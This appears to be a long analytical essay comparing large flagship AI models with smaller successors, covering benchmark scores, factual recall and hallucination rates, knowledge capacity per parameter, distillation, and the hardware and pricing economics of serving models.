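OpenAI's autumn releases provide both the strongest evidence against the pattern and the strongest evidence for it. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time. Artificial Analysis's first result, quoted by Willison, was a tie at 61 between the two. Astra used fewer tokens, but its higher prices outweighed the saving, according to the company's launch text in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial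 Analysis benchmarks*, so the larger model was worse value on its first day.

Artificial Analysis then changed the index twice within a week. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly mastered, and added AA-Briefcase and a test of reading long professional documents. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on that version. Version 4.3 added a harder set of terminal tasks and a test of business workflows, and Astra's lead grew to six points, 53 to 47. Given their weights in the index, the two newest tests account for about 2.3 of those six points.

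On that version, all five of Astra's effort settings were on the cost-performance frontier, from $0.82 a task at low effort to $3.26 at max, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.5 times the price per token, so it used about 36% fewer tokens. Astra, a large model, offset much of its higher price by needing fewer tokens, the reverse of Sonnet 5's problem.

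Astra was the same model on 3 and 9 September, and only the tests had changed. Strong and very strong models get similar scores on easy tests, so the newer versions of the tests probably measured Astra's value better. They may also have suited Astra by chance. Artificial Analysis had been planning the changes for months, so it is unlikely to have chosen them to favour Astra.

Astra lost its advantage over smaller models within the month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol, priced at $2 and $10. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer Sol scores one point less than Astra and costs $0.72 a task. Astra cost $0.82 a task even at its lowest effort setting, so a buyer who could accept Sol's score had no reason to use Astra at any setting.

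The result held on version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27, while Astra cost $1.42 to $6.24 depending on the setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored as high as 57, so it was still worth considering for buyers who needed the extra two points.

GPT-6.1 Sol's cost advantage over Astra came mostly from its lower token prices. Its main token prices were a fifth of Astra's, and its price for cached input was a tenth. Its total bill was 22% of Astra's, which implies that it used between 1.1 and 2.2 times as many tokens, depending on how many of them were cached input. At a fifth of the price, Sol could have used up to five times as many tokens without costing more than Astra.

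GPT-6.1 Sol also cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, although it produced 10% to 30% more output tokens. Only the price of cached input changed, falling by half. That price cut could explain the whole saving only if cached input had made up more than 60% of GPT-6 Sol's bill, so the newer model probably used fewer input tokens as well.

General progress cannot explain a cost 4.5 times lower after only 26 days. Even at a 75-fold yearly decline, the fastest rate that Roodman and Bye measured, prices would fall only about 1.4-fold in that time. Astra's price, a more efficient design in Sol or both must account for most of the difference. OpenAI could have trained Sol on Astra's outputs, but the scores would be the same if the two models had instead shared new data and training methods.

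On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It cut Astra's main prices by 20%, to $8 and $40, and its cached input price by 60%, but left Sol's prices unchanged. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as the original Astra, and cost roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of what the original Astra cost. That is about a quarter less than GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same token prices. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

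The new Astra scored five points higher than the old one, so it stayed ahead of the smaller model, which matched the old Astra's score. OpenAI models at various settings made up most of the cost-performance frontier, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta.

GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, mainly because of a 14-point drop on a question-answering test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Leaving out facts also saves tokens, so the change that lowered this score may also explain some of the fall in Sol's cost per task.

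## Knowledge and hard-task tests: what smaller models lose

GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra's average score for about 15% of the cost, but an average can stay level while one ability falls and another rises. Smaller models are most clearly weaker at recalling facts, which Artificial Analysis measures separately.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from tax to programming languages. Models answer from memory, without search or documents, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The test yields three figures:

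accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Accuracy measures how much a model can recall. The hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The table uses the 2025 results, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

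| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better net score, because it usually declined to answer when unsure.

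A developer can train a model of any size to decline to answer. In September 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Accuracy depends much more on size. At the test's launch, larger open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking led on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), although the smaller Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than some of them because it guessed less. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of what a smaller model has lost, though a cautious model also scores low on it.

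### Where recent smaller models fall short

Opus 5 tied with Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 but recalled fewer facts, as Artificial Analysis said it expected given their size classes. The loss seems confined to facts, since Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and beat it on long office projects.

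Opus 5's accuracy was seven points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from guessing more often, since some guesses will be right.

Sonnet 5 also fell short on reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, it matched or slightly beat Opus 4.8 on office work but scored only 17% on CritPt, behind the Opus and Fable models. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, had scored 3%. CritPt has 71 challenges, so 17% is about 12 of them, and a few more or fewer correct answers would change the score noticeably.

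Scores on CritPt also don't consistently rise with model size. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-sized model, scored higher than both Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model at the time. Prices may not reflect how the two companies' models differ in size, but this ranking is hard to explain if physics reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters.

GPT-6.1 Sol improved on GPT-6 Sol in both factual knowledge and hard tasks within a week. Artificial Analysis reported that its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose eight points and its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. The share of wrong answers also fell, so more guessing cannot explain the gain in accuracy. The model also gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult command-line tasks, and five on Humanity's Last Exam.

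GPT-6.1 Sol still hallucinated slightly more often than Astra, whose rate was 51% according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, it trailed Astra by two points at maximum effort but led by one at the next setting down. The published accuracy gain is relative to GPT-6 Sol, so it doesn't show how many fewer facts GPT-6.1 Sol recalls than Astra.

### How much a parameter can store

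A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how many bits of information a model had to store to answer questions about them. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after training on each fact 100 times.

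Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how far each model could compress them. The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method with a different family of small models and found about 0.8 bits. In both studies capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger can hold about ten times as many facts, whichever figure is right.

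Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains about 47 bits of information, excluding the name. The table shows the maximum number of these biographies that models with 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters could store under training conditions the researchers tested.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact shown 1,000 times | 2 | 4.3 billion | 43 billion |
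| Each fact shown 100 times | 1 | 2.1 billion | 21 billion |
| 100 times, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | 0.05 | 0.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| The same, with a label marking the useful text | 0.5 | 1.1 billion | 11 billion |

Within each row, the larger model stores ten times as much knowledge as the smaller one. But the smaller model in the first row stores about four times as much as the larger one in the third, so a well-trained successor can store more knowledge than a larger predecessor that uses its parameters inefficiently. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models trained on artificial facts, and real models must also use their parameters for grammar and reasoning.

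Allen-Zhu and Li also found that storing parameters at 8 bits each did not reduce a model's knowledge capacity, but 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so quantising a small model to 4 bits further reduces the knowledge it can store. Mixture-of-experts models kept most of their capacity. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored just 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. A successor can therefore use few parameters per token and still recall a great deal, if it has many in total.

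The ceiling need not apply to reasoning, because a rule can replace the cases it covers. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that memorised every product would need an enormous table, while the method of long multiplication fits in a paragraph. No such rule gives the year in which a particular bridge opened. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace some of what they had memorised with reusable patterns. Better training can keep finding shorter rules, so a model of fixed size can improve at reasoning for a long time.

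### Estimating size from recall

If facts take up space in a model, a test of rare facts should show roughly how large the model is. Li (2026) built such a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of rarity, including the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li ran it on 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. On the fitted line, the two models in the example above would score about 56% and 72%.

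A tenfold increase in capacity adds only 16 points because facts differ greatly in how often they appear in training text. Each increase lets a model learn rarer facts, but the test covers the whole range. Shrinking a model therefore lowers its score more on some facts than on others. A tenfold difference in size changed the score by about seven points on the most common facts, 30 on moderately rare ones, and only two on the rarest, since even the largest models knew few of those.

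Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different test in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Within the Llama family, models with ten times the parameters scored about 22 points higher on quality, while across all four model families, scores were about eight points higher on topics with ten times the literature.

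For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 models, and nothing on the rarest facts. A buyer who raises the effort setting on a small model can therefore get better reasoning but few extra facts.

Li also looked at whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. The table gives the monthly change in score at a fixed number of parameters. Scores on the four established tests come from the models' developers.

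| Test | Open models compared | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

At that rate, a model of fixed size gains about 24 points a year on GPQA and about one on rare facts. Some of the GPQA gain may come from newer models having seen the questions in training, but a difference this large fits the theory well. In early 2025, o3-mini likewise beat GPT-4.5 on science questions but fell far behind it on SimpleQA. Distillation seems to show the same pattern. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen3-8B, the model gained ten points on a mathematics competition and none on GPQA, which needs more stored knowledge.

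Li's estimates for closed models are much less reliable than the trend. Li calculates that 90% of them should fall within a factor of about 3.2 of the true size. One outside check is Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters; Li's estimate was 2 trillion. Li estimates Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

Refusals also distort the results, because the test scores them as failures and Anthropic's newer models refuse often. In one of the harder tiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Li's method gives Opus 4.8 about 236 billion parameters and the cheaper Sonnet 5 about 584 billion, though Opus 4.8 is probably the larger model.

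In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined the first version of Li's paper, which estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code treated negative scores as zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li's revised method gives 4.7 trillion. Li agreed that the first version could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that an AI agent had helped produce it in about four days. The finding that recall at a fixed size has stayed flat held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

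That finding covers open models, and some recent gains in closed models look too fast for it to explain. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose eight points in a week while its main price stayed the same. On Li's scale, a gain of eight points would take about three times as many parameters, though AA-Omniscience uses a different scale. OpenAI may have enlarged the model, or it may have improved how well the model retrieves what it had already stored. A model can score well below the limit set by what it has stored. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, one of the models in Li's study, gained 17 points just by reasoning before it answered.

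### Brittleness and inflated benchmarks

Epoch AI has remarked that heavily distilled models seem brittle, meaning that they do well on familiar tasks but fail on slightly different ones, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It gave no measurements, but the idea is plausible. Students trained on a teacher's text see few of their own mistakes, so their errors may compound, and developers choose the teacher's examples partly from the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain.

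If smaller models' scores were inflated, they should fall further than large models' scores when the questions are new. The GPT-5.6 family allows a rough check, because OpenAI released its three sizes together and Artificial Analysis later replaced several of the tests with harder ones.

| Model | Index version 4.1, July | Version 4.3, September | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 |
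| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 13 |

The smaller models fell one point more than the largest, which is too little to show that their earlier scores were inflated. The two versions share some tests, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

Results are similar on private tests, whose tasks developers cannot train on directly. Opus 5 beat the larger Fable 5 on one such test, AA-Briefcase, and GPT-6.1 Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on another, FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis has published some of the AA-Omniscience questions and withheld the rest. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compared 86 models in October 2026 and found their scores on the two sets almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991, so the models had gained nothing measurable from the published questions.

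None of these results directly tests distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which of these models had larger teachers. A direct test would start with a documented teacher and student that score equally on familiar problems, then change the wording, tools or length of the tasks and compare how far each model's score fell. The evidence from commercial releases counts against the claim that small successors in general have inflated scores, but it doesn't show whether heavy distillation makes a particular model brittle.

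Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful large models are at work. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A buyer who finds that a cheap model is less useful than its scores suggest therefore can't assume that the flagship would close the gap.

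### The argument for a minimum size

Li's account of how models use their parameters strengthens Epoch AI's suggestion that general agents have a minimum size. Some parameters store facts, some support skills such as reasoning, and some handle language. Better training can reduce the number needed for skills and language, but a model still needs enough parameters to store the facts its work requires.

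If a job needed 100 billion bits of knowledge, a model storing 2 bits per parameter would need at least 50 billion parameters, and one storing 1 bit per parameter would need at least 100 billion. Nobody has measured how many bits a general agent needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits, which an ideally trained model with 7 billion parameters could store. If an agent needed only that much, the minimum size would be far below that of today's flagships. However, real models of about 7 billion parameters recall much less, and Li used one to mark the end of only the second of the seven tiers.

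Smaller models may be limited in how much they can reason within a single pass, as well as in how many facts they know. Epoch AI noted that models are getting better at this kind of reasoning, which doesn't involve writing out steps, and that the improvement may depend on larger models. If so, a small model would have to write out steps that a large one doesn't need to, and it would have more chances to make mistakes on a long task.

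Experiments do show that some abilities require a minimum model size. Smith and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored only about 5% on references, because models below a certain size mostly filled in a standard citation format with invented details. In the on-policy experiments, no teacher raised a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score on mathematics problems much above 40%. Both results concern models far smaller than the successors that buyers usually compare with flagships.

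On agent tasks, the gaps between large and small models released together are wide, but they have not stayed constant. GPT-4.1 mini solved fewer than half as many software repairs as GPT-4.1. On the computer-use test OSWorld, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on version 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task. A month later Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest model, scored 72.4% on version 2.1, compared with 15.7% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but a 57-point jump in one generation means that Haiku 4.5 was far below any hard limit for its price class. There is probably a minimum size that varies by task, but outsiders cannot tell how close commercial models are to it because their sizes are secret.

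### Search and supplied documents

Missing facts matter less if the model can look them up. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow this, but most agents can search the web or read the user's files. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models did substantially better on the search tasks in Google's benchmark than on questions they had to answer from memory. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each set is.

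Results on the office tests support the same reply. Sonnet 5 kept up with Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA, which lets models browse the web, and on AA-Briefcase, which supplies source files, despite scoring lower on knowledge-heavy tests.

Much paid work may not require the facts that smaller models lose. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 20 depends on a rare fact the model must supply from memory, and that the smaller model gets such facts right ten percentage points less often. It would then fail one extra task in 200. Opus 5 cost $0.72 less per task than Fable 5, so the larger model would be worth its price only if each extra failure cost more than $144. A mistake in a drafted email would rarely cost that much, but a mistake in legal or medical advice easily could.

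Search helps only if the model searches for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return useless results. The problem is worse when nothing in the request points to the missing fact. An agent reviewing a contract will not look up a recent court ruling unless something prompts it to.

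A model must also recognise that it needs to search. One that gives a wrong answer half the time when it doesn't know the right one, as Opus 5 did on AA-Omniscience, may not search. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate, such as Haiku 4.5, may suit work with search tools better than models that know more but hallucinate more.

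The facts that small models lack are also often poorly documented. Li checked rare entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, against other web pages, and between a third and nearly half of the entries considered for new kinds of question failed. Only a quarter of the listed company headquarters passed, and the others often failed because the company had moved. A larger model may have learned a rare fact from several sources, while a search can return a single outdated page.

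Looking things up also takes extra turns, which raise the bill, and some users cannot send confidential material to a search engine. Documents also cannot give a model a skill it lacks. Sonnet 5 scored low on CritPt, but researchers wrote those problems to be new, so it could not have found the answers by searching.

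## What it costs to serve a large model and a small one

Buyers accept a smaller model's gaps in knowledge because it costs less. Part of the saving comes from computing, since a small model usually needs less of it per token, and part comes from the developer's pricing, which can change overnight. Computing costs rise more slowly than total parameters, so a developer can sometimes run a very large model almost as cheaply as a small one.

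### What producing a token uses

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates the cost of a pass from the limits of the hardware. In simplified form:

chip time per token = arithmetic time or memory time, whichever is larger

arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters ÷ C

memory time = (weights ÷ batch + stored context) ÷ B

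C is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and B is the number of bytes it reads from memory per second. The weights are the model's parameters, measured in bytes. The batch is the number of requests that the chips handle in the same pass. Only the longer of the calculating and loading times counts, because a chip can calculate while it loads data.

The stored context holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Keeping them saves the model from recalculating them, but it has to read them all again for each token it writes. One read of the weights serves a whole batch of requests, but each request has its own stored context, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of context read per request.

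A mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic only on its active parameters, but different requests need different groups of parameters, called experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an example in *LatentMoE* (2026), has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. If the choice of experts is random, Erdil's formula implies that one request reads about 6% of the expert parameters, 16 requests read 64% and 64 requests read 98%. A large batch therefore reads nearly the whole model on every pass, and the model is cheap to run only if many requests share that read.

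Larger batches lower the cost of each token but make every user wait longer, so providers can sell the same model at several speeds. In OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cost three times the standard rate in the fastest mode. Eligible background requests cost 30% less than standard if the customer can wait two hours and 40% less if they can wait eight.

Reading a prompt is cheaper than writing an answer. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, so thousands of them share one read of the weights, and most of the cost is arithmetic. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output when contexts are short.

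With long contexts, how a model stores its context can affect cost more than the model's size does. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 gigabytes to write each token. On a chip that rents for $2 an hour, those reads cost about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters but stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading a context of the same length costs about $1 per million output tokens. However, its design needs more arithmetic.

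### A worked example

Suppose a parent is a mixture-of-experts model with 1,000 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and its successor is a dense model with 40 billion. The example uses these assumptions:

- Both run on NVIDIA GB200 chips, which *LatentMoE* lists at 10 quadrillion operations and 8 terabytes of memory reads per second.
- In practice the chips reach 70% of that arithmetic speed and 75% of that memory speed, the fractions Erdil uses for an older chip.
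- Each chip costs $1.86 an hour, the figure for a large cloud company that owns its chips in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*.
- Each parameter takes 4 bits, and there are 100 requests per chip, each with 10,000 tokens of context.
- The parent stores 60 kilobytes per token of context and the successor 40.

The table gives chip time per output token, in microseconds. The last row shows a dense model as large as the parent, for comparison.

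| Model and hardware | Arithmetic | Reading weights | Reading context | Cost per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor, 1 chip | 11 | 33 | 67 | $0.052 | 100 |
| Parent, 8 chips | 14 | 104 | 100 | $0.105 | 49 |
| Parent, 64 chips | 14 | 13 | 100 | $0.058 | 88 |
| Dense model, 1,000 billion parameters, 64 chips | 286 | 13 | 100 | $0.148 | 35 |

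On 64 chips, the parent costs 13% more per token than its successor, although it has 25 times as many parameters. On eight chips it costs twice as much, because 800 requests share each read of the weights instead of 6,400. The dense model costs nearly three times as much as the successor because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

Only the ratios in this example mean much, because it leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data, the arithmetic on stored context, idle chips, staff and the cost of training. Real prices are far higher. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens.

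The most important omission is data exchange. Erdil's full model includes it and gives a much less favourable result for mixture-of-experts models on servers with eight of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. At speeds chosen to suit typical buyers, DeepSeek-V3 cost $1.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.31 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B and $0.27 for the dense Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek-V3 cost about four times as much as Llama 3 70B, despite having about half as many active parameters. Its cheapest set-up needed 54 chips, while Llama 3 70B's needed seven.

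### Why racks of linked chips favour large models

When a developer spreads experts over many chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Erdil points out that the amount of data depends on how many experts each token uses, so adding chips beyond that number hardly increases it. The speed of the links matters more than the number of chips. In an H100 server, a chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from the other seven chips but only 50 from chips in other servers.

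NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips with fast links that let each chip reach the others' memory. According to *LatentMoE*, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive as much. A model can spread its experts over 64 chips without using any slow links. When NVIDIA's engineers rearranged a training job to keep each group of experts within one rack, throughput rose by 20%, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). That job was reinforcement learning, which includes steps that serving customers doesn't require.

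SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, compares the rack with older H200 chips for DeepSeek-R1. The costs are per million tokens.

| Speed for each user | GB200 rack | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 59 tokens per second | $0.10 | $0.81 |
| 98 tokens per second | $0.21 | $2.23 |
| 136 tokens per second | $1.05 | $8.57 |

The rack cuts the cost by a factor of 8 to 11, even though each of its chips costs about 50% more per hour. Part of the saving comes from the newer chips, not the links. In *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, the analyst firm Signal65 compared the rack with newer eight-chip servers and still found a large gap. For fast reasoning work, the rack's cost per token was as low as a fifteenth of the alternatives'. The eight-chip servers ran into communication limits on DeepSeek-R1 but did well on dense models and smaller mixture-of-experts models. Signal65 used SemiAnalysis's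 data, so the two results are not independent.

The rack is not always cheaper. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, serving the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 Pro at a very high speed, 200 tokens per second for each user, cost $1.41 per million tokens on B300 chips, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on an older GB200 rack. The systems ran different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. In a test with long agent sessions, none of the systems with results reached that speed.

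Uneven demand can also reduce the benefit, since the other chips have to wait for the one that holds a heavily used expert. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) tests a faster way for chips to exchange data when running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, on eight chips and on a GB200 rack. Its tests spread tokens perfectly evenly over the experts, which real requests may not do.

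Some software improvements also help large models more than small ones. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, using its own probabilities to accept or reject them so that the output has the same distribution as if it had worked alone. Erdil estimates that, at a fixed cost per token and with 80% of the proposed tokens accepted, a draft model with 8 billion parameters makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. A small model can therefore make a large one better value.

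### Cached input and the cost of agents

An agent resends its whole history at every step. Caching lets the provider reuse the stored context from the previous request and process only what is new, instead of processing everything again.

The cache works only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the old one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's agent software preserves this match by adding new messages and tool results only at the end of the history and always listing tools in the same order. A program that put the current time at the top of every prompt would lose the benefit, because everything after the time would need processing again.

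The 60-turn agent in the earlier example reread 5.31 million tokens, added 180,000 to the cache and wrote 30,000. The table shows what the same work would cost at OpenAI's list prices.

| Model | Rereading | Adding to the cache | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.31 | $2.25 | $1.50 | $9.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.12 | $1.80 | $1.20 | $5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.53 | $0.45 | $0.30 | $1.28 |

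Without a cache, the Sol bill would be $11.28, nearly nine times as high. A developer can therefore change which model is better value for agents by changing only its price for cached input. GPT-6 Astra's main prices were five times Sol's, but its cached input cost ten times as much, so its bill was seven times Sol's. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut every price, and therefore the bill, to four times Sol's. For the same token use, the ratio between the two bills fell by more than 40%.

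### Why price is not cost

Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 at a third of Opus 4.1's price, but outsiders could not tell from the price cut alone whether the new model was smaller. Anthropic might instead have served a model of the same size on better hardware or accepted a lower margin.

In September 2026, OpenAI halved Sol's price and cut Luna's by 50% to 58%. OpenAI said better inference (running a model to produce output) and better caching made the cuts possible (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). A spokesperson said the new prices were permanent. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol with cached input at half GPT-6 Sol's price and 95% below the price of fresh input (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*).

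The efficiency gains OpenAI has published are much smaller than some of its price cuts. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI reported that rewriting the low-level programs that run on its chips had cut serving costs by 20%, and that a better draft model had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, they cut costs by about 30%. Load balancing saved more, but the company gave no figure. The next day, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and left Sol's price unchanged. Sol's input had cost five times as much as Luna's and now cost 25 times as much. Either Luna benefited from much larger savings than the published ones, or OpenAI accepted a lower margin on it.

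Three weeks later OpenAI cut Sol's prices too, by 20% for input and a third for output, according to a thread on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The company described this cut as promotional. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers*, citing Reuters, reports that the cut came amid growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers.

Other price changes have even less to do with the cost of computing. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro at peak hours as at other times, according to Franzen. Google plans to double the prices of two Gemini Flash models on 1 January 2027. Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent in August, which kept the model cheaper per task than Opus 4.8.

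A chip shortage widens the dollar gap between serving a large model and serving a small one. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the main cost of serving one customer is being unable to serve another with the same chips. It cites Microsoft's finance chief, who said that Azure, the company's cloud business, would have grown over 40% if it had received all the new chips from two quarters. Microsoft gave some of them to its own products and researchers.

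Suppose a chip costs $1.86 an hour to own but can earn $10 an hour serving a popular small model. The developer has no reason to use it for a flagship that earns less. In the worked example, the parent runs on eight chips and needs twice as much chip time per token as its successor. To earn $10 per chip-hour, the developer must charge $0.57 per million tokens for the parent and $0.28 for the successor. To cover only the $1.86 ownership cost, it must charge $0.11 and $0.05. The parent's price is about twice the successor's in both cases, but the saving from choosing the successor is about five times larger when chips are scarce.

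Margins can also change the price ratio between large and small models. A developer can charge a high margin on a flagship with no equal, while a small model has to compete with open models that any cloud company can serve. The price gap narrows when a rival releases a comparable flagship, and widens when companies start a price war over small models.

### What cheaper serving does to the successor's advantage

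In the worked example, moving the parent from eight chips to a rack cuts its cost per token from 2.04 times the successor's to 1.13 times. If prices follow costs and the successor needs 1.5 times as many tokens per task, it costs about a quarter less per task than its parent before the move. After the move it costs about a third more, which makes it the worse buy even if it learned everything the parent could teach it.

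Lowering both models' costs by the same percentage can favour the parent, even though the ratio between the costs stays the same. If the parent costs $5 per task and the successor $1, the successor saves the buyer $4 per task. If both prices then fall by 80%, it saves $0.80. The cost of correcting mistakes doesn't fall with the price of tokens. If the successor's extra unnoticed errors cost $1 per task, as in the earlier example, the price cut makes the parent the better buy.

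Better engineering can also make the successor cheaper to serve, for example through a mixture-of-experts design with very few active parameters or a more compact stored context. The small model's price advantage had not generally collapsed by late 2026, since GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task. The published evidence doesn't establish how much of that gap comes from computing costs and how much from margins.

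### Teachers that were never on sale

Comparing a parent model with its successor is informative about distillation only if the parent was the teacher. Stratechery quotes a statement by Anthropic that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers, but this describes the industry in general, not any specific pair of models. A developer's best teacher may also be a model that the public cannot buy.

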